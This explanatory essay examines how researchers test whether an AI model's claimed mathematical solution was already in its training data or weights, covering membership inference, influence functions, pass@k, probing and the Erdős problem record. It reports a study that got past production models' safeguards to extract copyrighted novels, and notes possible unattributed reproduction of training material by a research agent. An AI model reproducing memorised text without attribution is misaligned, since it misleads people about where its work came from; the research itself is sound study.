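The test ranked 1,000 texts as the most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. Guessing would have found about 500, because half of all the candidates were in the data. If a text had only a 1% chance of being in the data to begin with, the same evidence would raise that chance to only about 2.4%. The test also involves training 128 models comparable to the one being tested, which nobody outside the leading companies could afford to do for those companies' models.

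Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models, but only if the examiner tests many documents together. Suppose that training on a text shifts its score by a tenth of the usual spread between texts. That shift is too small to detect in one text. But if the examiner compares the average score of 2,000 papers from a journal with that of 2,000 similar papers that the model cannot have seen, the difference is about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. This might show that the developer had collected the journal, but not whether the data included the one paper with the proof. The two sets must also be alike in every other respect, because any other difference between them can produce a false positive (*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, 2026).

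### Why the false positive rate is unknown

In the worked example, the mathematician knew her test's false positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that for a large closed model nobody can know it. The rate that matters is

FPR = Pr(the test flags x, given that the developer trained the model without x).

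To measure it, an examiner would have to train the model repeatedly on the same data with x removed, and count how often the test still flagged x. She has neither the data nor the money. Researchers have tried several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues object to each:

- *Texts from after the training cutoff.* These differ from older texts in topic and vocabulary, as WikiMIA shows.
- *Texts from just before and just after the cutoff.* They are more alike, but the method says nothing about older texts. The developer may also have collected a given source long before the official cutoff, or added some material after it.
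- *Unpublished drafts of the same text.* A finished version differs from its drafts in quality, and its publication changes what other people write.

To illustrate the last objection, they imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every passage of the Harry Potter books from its training data. A model trained on the remaining data would still assign the published text a higher probability than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because the data include many reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

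A well-known theorem is similarly discussed in surveys, lecture notes and forum posts. Some of these may contain the proof, while others may only mention that the theorem exists. A test that responds to both kinds of text might appeal to someone who only wants to know whether the solution was in the data in any form, but it cannot distinguish between them.

Zhang and colleagues have in mind a court's standard of proof. A historian of mathematics could accept weaker evidence and work with a rough estimate of the false positive rate, but this would not help her much, because most of the tests are close to guessing.

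### Planted text

The problem disappears if someone plants random text before the developer collects the data. Suppose that a website adds a random nine-digit number to a page. Later, an examiner ranks all 10⁹ possible numbers by the probability that the model gives to each in that position. If the model did not train on the page, the real number is no more likely to rank near the top than any other, so

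FPR ≤ k / 10⁹,

where k is the lowest rank that she will accept as a positive result. If the real number is among the top thousand, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a million. She does not need to retrain anything, because the randomness comes from the choice of number and not from the training. The guarantee depends on the number having no effect on anything else that people publish, so the website should put it where only automated collection software will read it.

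Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which a publisher adds by using a secret random key to favour certain words throughout a text. According to research they cite, an examiner can detect that a model was trained on watermarked text even if that text makes up only 5% of its training data.

Neither technique helps with a paper that is already public. A mathematics journal could use them for new papers, and a positive result would then show that a page was in the training data, but not that the model used the proof on that page. A negative result would show little, because a model can train on a page without retaining a meaningless number from it.

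### Passages that a model can reproduce

The third kind of evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. Researchers usually give a model 50 tokens from a document and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. If U continuations are roughly equally plausible and the examiner tries P prompts, the chance of an accidental match is at most about P/U. Even with only two plausible choices for each token, U would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

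In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested whether 14 models with public weights had memorised passages from 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words.

Companies that offer models to the public add safeguards against this. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems in 2025 and in some cases got past the safeguards. It recovered 95.8% of the same novel, almost word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The low figure for GPT-4.1 does not show that it had memorised less of the novel, because the system refused to continue after the first chapter.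 Across the eleven in-copyright books tested, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

Failure is weak evidence even without safeguards. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that their test had correctly identified, and could not recover any with a meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Suppose that a paper is as likely as not to be in the training data, and that an examiner could extract one in twenty such papers. A failed attempt then lowers the probability from 50% only to

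(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%.

Matching the steps of a standard proof is weak evidence that a model copied it. Unlike a passage in a novel, a short proof may have only a few natural forms, so two people working independently can write nearly the same one. Reproducing an old paper's unusual notation, digression or misprint would be much stronger evidence, though the model may have learned the passage from another copy. In the deletion experiments of Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, models could still complete many passages after the researchers had removed every exact copy from the training data.

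### Which documents influenced an answer

Someone with access to both the weights and the training data can also ask which documents made a particular answer more likely. Influence functions estimate, without any retraining, how much the answer's probability would change if the developer deleted a document and retrained the model.

Training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over all documents as small as possible. If document x counted slightly more, by an extra weight ε, the best weights would shift by approximately

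−ε H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here ∇L(x) lists how quickly the loss on x changes as each weight changes, and H is a table that describes how the average loss curves around θ. Multiplying this shift by ∇f, which lists how quickly the log-probability f of the answer changes with each weight, gives the influence of x on the answer:

I(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

A model with one weight, θ, shows how the estimate works. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 5, and H is 1. The 9 is one of three numbers, so the formula gives a drop in θ of (9 − 5)/3 when it is deleted, to about 3.67. The correct new value is 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The estimate is poor because one number out of three is a large share of the data, but with a million numbers it would be almost exact.

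A language model's loss has a far more complicated shape than this, and for 7 billion weights H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore had to simplify a great deal when they studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights:

- They estimated H from 100,000 documents and treated the layers of the network as independent.
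- They left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.
- They ranked 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. Ranking all the pretraining data for one question would have cost about as much as pretraining itself.
- They ignored the data from the later stage that taught the models to follow instructions.

They checked the scores in a smaller experiment by removing the most influential documents from that later stage's data and retraining a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

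Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions that required simple calculations, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the calculation questions, they found it twice with the smaller model, each time spread over separate documents, and never with the larger one. But other documents in the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

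The documents that most influenced the model's calculations tended to show a method. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for each slope question included at least one that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula. A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to the others. This mostly did not happen with control questions that looked similar but needed no calculation, although some of the shared influence seemed to come from the way the documents laid out their steps.

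This is some of the most direct evidence that a language model can work from a method in its data without copying the answer. But the sample was a small part of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied on rare documents it missed. They think this is unlikely, because the sample contained answers that had little influence and the influential documents were clearly relevant. They also say that their results are evidence, not proof, and that models may still retrieve answers in other cases. The questions were school exercises that the models usually got right, so the study cannot show how a model finds a proof that experts have missed.

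*Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions in controlled conditions and found that highly ranked documents were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were looking for. The results depended on the method, the size of the model and the kind of property. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, the top document for one calculation was unrelated to the question. Some document always ranks first, so a high rank alone does not show that it was a source.

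Influence functions could still help with a disputed proof, because they do not depend on matching words. For the factual questions, some of the influential documents gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese. A developer could rank its documents by their influence on a proof and ask specialists to read the top few hundred. Outsiders cannot do this for a closed model, because they do not have its weights or data.

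## Can we tell whether a solution was already in the trained model?

Researchers can search the training data for a document that could have been the source of a solution. Without pointing to any document, a sceptic can also claim that the trained model already had the solution and that the people who announced it only drew it out. Researchers can test that claim on the model itself, but they first have to decide what "had" means.

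### Stored, elicitable or derivable

A model might already have a solution in any of three senses:

- *Stored.* The weights encode the solution itself, and the model can reproduce it without working it out, as some models can reproduce passages of novels.
- *Elicitable.* Some prompt, sampling procedure or small amount of further training makes the model output the solution, although it doesn't normally do so.
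- *Derivable.* The model can work out the solution from other things its weights encode, given enough computing time.

Suppose a model correctly states that 1,022,117 is 1,009 × 1,013. It may have memorised a table of factors, or it may have done the divisions. It may also have needed a particular prompt, such as an instruction to try the primes in order. The output is the same in each case, so one success shows only that this model could produce the answer with this prompt and this much computation. Written-out divisions make a derivation more likely, but the model could also have memorised a worked example.

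A solution is latent in the model if some procedure can recover it from the weights but the model does not normally output it. Only a stored solution would support an accusation of copying, but it would not prove it, because the model may have found the solution itself during reinforcement learning.

### What a thousand attempts can show

The simplest way to look for a latent solution is to ask many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

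pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible selections of k attempts would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If 2 out of 10 attempts are correct, for example, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct one. The other 64 contain at least one, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%. For a set of problems, pass@k is the average over the problems, which is roughly the share the model can solve within k attempts.

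A language model can produce almost any solution if k, the number of attempts, is large enough. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, the model assigns some probability to every token, and therefore to every possible proof. If a proof has 2,000 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the chance of producing that exact text in one attempt is about 10⁻⁶⁰². The chance of producing the proof in any wording is higher, but saying that a model "can produce this proof" still means little without the number of attempts.

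Short answers cause another problem. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses blindly has p = 1/1,000, and in 1,024 attempts succeeds with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%.

If each answer has 1,000 equally likely values and a model gets 1,024 attempts per problem, blind guessing would produce at least one correct answer on about 19 of 30 problems. Such an answer contains log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, and using the answer key to pick out one correct attempt among 1,024 supplies 10 bits, which is enough to specify the whole answer. A computer program or a complete proof may take thousands of bits to specify, so those 10 bits are a tiny part of it, and almost everything else must have come from the model and its prompt.

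### Does reward training add abilities?

Repeated sampling is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model using a verifier. If the model could solve the same problems before this training, given enough attempts, the training may only have made it produce those solutions more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model, they report these results on 821 competition-level mathematics problems that they had kept out of the reward training:

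| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On one mathematics test, training nearly tripled a model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell. On another, a base model with 32 billion weights solved a larger share of problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did, by about nine percentage points.

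The formula shows how both changes can happen at once. If training raises p from 1% to 30% on one problem, the model becomes far more useful, but its pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. If training lowers p from 1% to 0.01% on another problem, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 2.5%.

The base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could. Out of 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a run of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

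Those counts are weak evidence by themselves, because blind guessing would be expected to solve about 19 AIME problems given 1,024 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On a set of school mathematics questions, they found at least one valid argument for 24 of the base model's 25 hardest solved problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. After removing easily guessed AIME problems, they found at least one valid argument for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. The programming results showed the same pattern and are better evidence, because a guess is very unlikely to pass every test of a program.

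The researchers conclude that this kind of training does not take a model's reasoning beyond what the base model could already do. They also tested distillation by training a model on long solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model did better than its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect added ability when it comes from a stronger model.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August 2026 overview, gives a theoretical version of the sceptical case. It cites Wu and Choi for the argument that standard reward training cannot make a model produce outputs to which the original model gave a probability of exactly zero. This limit matters little in practice if the original model gives nearly every text some probability. A more important limit is that training can only reward attempts the model makes. If a success would take a trillion attempts, it will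 probably never occur during training.

The best-known reply is ProRL, which continued reward training for much longer. The same overview says that ProRL expanded the range of solvable problems on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's gains were on tasks where the base model did poorly, including puzzles with two-dimensional figures made of letters.

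Sun and colleagues ran a more controlled test of their own. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the sequence of colours on a tape, and invented a programming notation for it. One family of puzzles asks for a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reward training failed too, because a model that never succeeds has no success to strengthen. The researchers then trained it in two stages:

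1. They gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 steps this stopped helping, and almost no program passed every test.
2. They switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the model went on to solve the whole family.

If the base model failed 128 times on each of 100 test puzzles, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000. Success after training is therefore hard to describe as sharpening something the model already did. The researchers wrote the puzzles in a notation they say no model could have seen, so the finished programs were not stored in the model either. But the model may well have known how to detect patterns in a sequence, which is a standard programming exercise. Training first on puzzles about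 regular patterns also led to success, while training first on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

The rewards could also have carried a lot of information. At the researchers' standard settings, the model wrote 48 × 16 = 768 programs per step, or about 346,000 in 450 steps. When fewer than 1% succeed, each pass-or-fail verdict carries at most about 0.08 bits, so the verdicts could have supplied up to 28,000 bits in total, in addition to the partial credit. With that much information, training could have taught the model something new.

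The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit. In separate experiments with simulations of bouncing balls, a model trained on individual skills could combine them in 60% to 70% of new cases, up from nearly zero. It still failed almost completely when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly. These results match Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas and changing the framework.

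Results from 2026 have made the dispute less of a choice between two positions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during training. A model can gain these problems and still solve fewer in total if it loses more of the others. But some of the gains would also occur by chance. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and has a 23% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 attempts without any training. A fair comparison therefore gives the base model a second set of attempts too. Another result in the study avoids this difficulty. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight training attempts, its overall pass@256 rose above the base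 model's.

Other researchers use outside help to extend what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that looks for problems slightly too hard for a model, adds a little guidance from a teacher, and then uses rewards to make the new solutions reliable. The model could then solve more problems, but part of what it needed to solve them came from the teacher.

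*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-weight model's pass@1024 rose early in reward training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. The researchers say that the early phase expanded the model's reasoning by discovering patterns that were "dormant during pretraining". Their description presents the patterns as both discovered and already latent. Either can seem right, because a solution that was rare before reward training can be missing from 1,024 attempts but turn up in 1,000,000.

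I would expect fewer arguments of this kind if researchers reported results for each problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer does. It also separates three effects that a single score combines: preserving rare solutions, making known ones reliable, and finding new ones. The evidence suggests that reward training often makes known solutions more reliable and can lead to new ones, depending on the base model, the task and the rewards.

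### Reading internal states

Sampling a model, even a million times, shows only what it outputs. Researchers with access to the weights can also train a probe, a small classifier whose inputs are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text. If a probe can distinguish nouns from other words using these numbers, for example, the researchers may conclude that the network represents parts of speech.

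The probe may have learned the task itself, though. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this can happen. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. They then set a control task, in which every distinct word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could only succeed by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

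- A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the internal numbers, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points.
- A probe with one additional layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

The larger probe was slightly more accurate, but we can infer much less about ELMo from its accuracy because it could learn almost any labelling. Reducing its middle layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely affected its accuracy on the real labels.

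The same objection applies more strongly to solutions. A network's internal state for the number 1,022,117 presumably encodes its digits. A powerful enough classifier could learn to factor the number from those digits, so its success would not be evidence that the model had the factors. If there is no limit on the classifier's power, anything that follows from the question can seem to be in the model's internal state.

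Random labels are an imperfect control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, even though other experiments in the paper suggested that it was the most selective probe. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. An internal state that clearly identifies each word makes any word-by-word labelling easier to learn.

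Researchers still use such controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, explains that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe used relevant structure or something incidental. In another November paper, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover an answer. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

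### Facts that a model ranks first but never states

Probes can also show whether a model encodes facts that it fails to state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models about 1,700 questions on four subjects: who someone married, who made a product, who wrote a book, and which record label an artist was on. For each question they proceeded as follows:

1. They sampled 1,000 answers from the model, and added the correct answer if it was missing.
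2. A language model marked every answer as correct or incorrect.
3. The researchers ranked the answers using the model's observable probabilities, including how likely it was to generate each answer and how likely it was to call the answer true when asked.
4. They ranked the answers again with a linear probe, which they had trained on about 2,000 other questions.
5. For each ranking, they calculated the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer was higher.

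For one question, about which company makes the Volvo B58 bus, the candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives eight pairs. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model was far more likely to generate "BMW" than either correct answer. Ranking answers by how likely the model was to generate them put the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, while the probe did so in all eight. The model never generated "Volvo Buses" in its 1,000 attempts.

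On average, the probe scored 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best observable measure. The gap ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. A low pass@1,000 therefore does not show that a model lacks the relevant information.

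Gekhman and colleagues tested their linear probe on new questions, so it could not have memorised the answers. It may still have relied partly on general plausibility, such as whether a name suits an artist's country. Someone also had to supply the correct answer before the probe could identify it. The experiment therefore shows that the models' internal states often contain information that favours the correct answer, but it does not show that anyone could have extracted that answer without already knowing it.

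The result also doesn't carry over easily from facts to proofs. Nobody can work out from the question alone which label signed an obscure singer, so ranking the right label first is evidence of stored information. But a model can check the steps of a proof, so one that ranks a correct proof above a thousand faulty ones may only be good at finding mistakes, just as a referee can approve a proof she couldn't have found herself.

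### Knowledge that seemed to be gone

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a trained model, for example by training it not to answer questions about a dangerous subject. Even if the model then fails every question on the subject, its weights may still contain the information. In experiments on such "unlearning", brief further training has often brought much of it back. Gekhman and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model that stops recalling a fact after further training can still encode information about it.

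To test whether removed facts are still in a model's weights, researchers can use facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the birthdays of unrelated people. They remove all the birthdays, retrain the model on half of them, and test it only on the other half, since the retraining could have taught the first half again. If the model recovers birthdays from the other half, they must still have been in its weights, because the retraining text did not contain them. A second model that never learned the birthdays serves as a control and should do no better than chance.

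For a theorem, the facts can't be split into unrelated halves in this way. If researchers retrain a model on neighbouring results and it then proves the theorem, the retraining may have brought back a stored proof or given the model what it needed to derive one, so the control model is more important here. If the control learns to prove the theorem just as quickly from the same results, there is no reason to think the first model had kept the proof.

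### Why failed attempts settle so little

Recovering a solution from a trained model shows that it was recoverable by that method, as long as the method did not supply it. Failing to recover a solution does not show that it was absent, because a better method might find it. Gekhman and colleagues found information that 1,000 samples had missed, and relearning experiments can find information that a model no longer reveals in its answers. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same from a model's behaviour.

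Random information is an exception. If someone picks a nine-digit number by lottery after training, the weights cannot contain any information about it, and no method of reading them can give a better than one in 10⁹ chance of guessing it. But a theorem follows from axioms that any model trained on mathematics has probably seen, so no similar argument can show that the model lacks the means to prove it.

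A sceptic can therefore always say that a solution was already in the trained model and nobody had found the right prompt. That claim has little content if no result could count against it.

### Making a claim of latency testable

The claim becomes testable if it comes with a limit on how much the recovery procedure may add. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give such a measure for tasks. They define the complexity of a task T, given the weights θ, as

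C(T_δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program's length includes any prompts, training examples or changes to the weights that it contains, but not the code of standard software libraries.

Three pretrained models initially solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. Adding a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. That is far too little to teach a model English and arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must have come from the weights. But a smaller model, SmolLM3, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. That program is about ten million times larger, a difference we would hide by calling both abilities "latent".

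Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that no general method can compute the length of the shortest program. Any program that works gives an upper limit on the complexity, but a shorter one may exist, so failing to find a short program does not prove that the information is missing from the model. Their measure also does not limit how long a program may run, unlike measures of information that account for the amount of computation.

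Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of how much a model learns from further training. Before training on each example, they record how many bits the current model would need to specify the correct answer. They then subtract the average number of bits that the final model needs for a new answer, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L).

If four examples take 9, 4, 2 and 1 bits, and the final model needs 1 bit for each new answer, the bits above that level total 8 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 12. A broad improvement from so little information suggests that the training brought out an ability the model already had, since teaching a new one should take more. With random labels the total is close to zero, because memorising them does not help with new cases. The paper develops this measure through proofs and simplified models. The measure needs a supply of similar questions, so it cannot be applied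 directly to a single famous theorem.

For a single solution, someone who claims that a model already had it could commit in advance to four things:

1. *The length of the procedure.* It has to be much shorter than the solution, and every hint counts. A prompt that contains the main idea of a proof has supplied that idea.
2. *The number of attempts.* Picking one success out of k attempts adds up to log₂ k bits.
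3. *The computing time.* Without a limit, the procedure could search through every possible proof and not use the model at all.
4. *A control.* The same procedure should fail on a comparable model that has no reason to contain the solution, such as one trained only on much older documents.

Suppose a proof takes 20,000 bits to specify. If a 300-bit prompt produces it once in 1,024 attempts, the prompt and the choice of the correct attempt supplied at most 310 bits, so at least 19,690 came from the weights and the computation. To test whether those bits came mostly from the weights or the computation, researchers can give the model less computing time. A model that has stored the proof should still be able to write it out directly, but one that derives it should do much worse if it can't work through the problem first. Researchers can also change the problem slightly, since a stored proof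 will often no longer fit but a method may still work.

None of this would prove that a solution was absent from the weights. But a sceptic who claims it was there would have to say how much help the model should need to produce it, and if the model kept failing with that much help, that would count against the claim. For the disputed proofs, the developers hold most of the necessary records, including the prompts, the hints from mathematicians, the number of failed attempts and the computing time. Outsiders can sample from a closed model, but they need the developer's help to probe its internal states or retrain it.

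## How often has a claimed AI discovery turned out to be known already?

People who cannot inspect a model or its training data can still search the published literature for an earlier source of its solution. The longest record of such searches covers the thousands of problems that Paul Erdős posed in papers and letters before he died in 1996. Bloom's website lists more than 1,100 of them, and since October 2025 hobbyists, academics and companies have run AI systems on those marked as open.

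Tao set up a public wiki to track the results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives the wiki's counts up to the end of June 2026. For 57 problems, the wiki credits an AI system working without significant human help and lists no comparable literature. For 24, people found comparable literature only after the AI's solution. If all of these looked like discoveries at first, about 30% (24 of 81) turned out to have a precedent. This figure is rough because the wiki's categories overlap and include partial, incorrect and unverified solutions. It could also rise as people find more old papers.

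### Ten solutions in old papers

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be unsolved. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial results on others.

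Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which sounded as if the model had solved them itself. According to The Decoder, Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation" because "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

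Some of the criticism was inaccurate too. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. For Problem 339, at least, Sawhney says ChatGPT told him there was a reference. It was OpenAI's announcement that left out the sources. Sawhney and Sellke's report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists all ten solutions as previously published.

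The episode also showed that a problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. Bloom's site listed 685 open problems at the end of that month. In practice, the label meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution without finding one. Even before the AI searches, some of the problems Bloom moved from "open" to "solved" had been solved years earlier.

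### Thirteen useful answers from 700 problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe a more systematic attempt, led by Google DeepMind. They reported their failures as well as their successes. The selection had three stages:

1. In one week of December 2025, Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, attempted all 700 problems that were then marked open. Its built-in verifier, which assesses proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 answers.
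2. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly removed the answers that looked wrong. This left 27 candidates.
3. Specialists checked these candidates and searched for earlier solutions, asking outside experts when they could not tell whether a correct answer was new.

The team could not clearly grade 12 of the 212 answers. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a misreading of the question, often one that made it trivial. Only 13 solved the problem that Erdős had intended:

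| What Aletheia did | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the first known solution | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| Gave the first known solution to one part | 654, 935, 1040 | 3 |
| Worked out a solution that people later found in the literature | 397, 659, 1089 | 3 |
| Located a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

So 8 of the 13 had a prior source. A later Quanta Magazine article, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, lists four as new and nine as old, which suggests that one more has been reclassified as old.

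Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of their work was checking whether the correct solutions were already known and whether they addressed the intended problem. At one point they counted nine solutions as new, but they later removed four as they worked through the literature. They call the remaining five an upper limit on the number of new solutions because they may have missed other sources.

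They also claim little for those five. In their experts' opinion, none would be worth a research paper by itself. The solution to part of Problem 935 is at the level of a graduate exercise, and the solution to 652 follows immediately from a published theorem, which Aletheia cited with the wrong exponents. They consider only 1051, a question about when a certain infinite sum is irrational, to be of some wider interest. Its solution uses a classical idea, but they could not identify an earlier argument that had directly inspired it.

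The team read Aletheia's logs for the three rediscoveries to check that it had not copied the earlier solution during the run. The team could not tell from the logs whether the underlying model had learned the solution in training. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the risk that a system reproduces something from its training data without attribution.

They consider Problem 1089 a very likely case. It asks how many points in a high-dimensional space are enough to guarantee a given number of different distances. Two mathematicians had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia never opened that paper during the run but repeatedly mentioned its 1983 sequel. The sequel supplied half of the proof, and the other half is a short construction, so Aletheia could have worked out the answer rather than learned it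 from the 1981 paper.

### Where the earlier solutions were

Problem 397 asks about numbers of the form C(2m, m), the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. Can a product of such numbers equal a product of different ones in infinitely many ways? Aletheia gave a family of examples, the first of which is

C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49).

The first two factors multiply to 1,400 on the left and 5,544 on the right, and C(100, 50) is exactly 3.96 times C(98, 49), so the two sides are equal. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, together later found the same examples. People then discovered that essentially the same question had appeared on a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and someone on a forum about the test had called it "too easy".

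Olympiad problems and their solutions circulate widely online, so this one may well have been in both models' training data. Both systems gave the same examples, but that doesn't settle whether it was, because those examples may be the easiest to find.

On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced on Bloom's site that a language model had solved Problem 333, which he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem a model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that a 1977 paper by Erdős and a co-author had answered the question before Erdős published it. Barreto asked other users to search the literature more carefully, adding that he had now made this mistake twice and found it "gut-wrenching".

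An AI produced an apparently original solution to Problem 897, but users later found an essentially identical one in the literature. For Problem 659, a 2014 blog post already contained most of the argument but left out one configuration of points that a full solution has to deal with.

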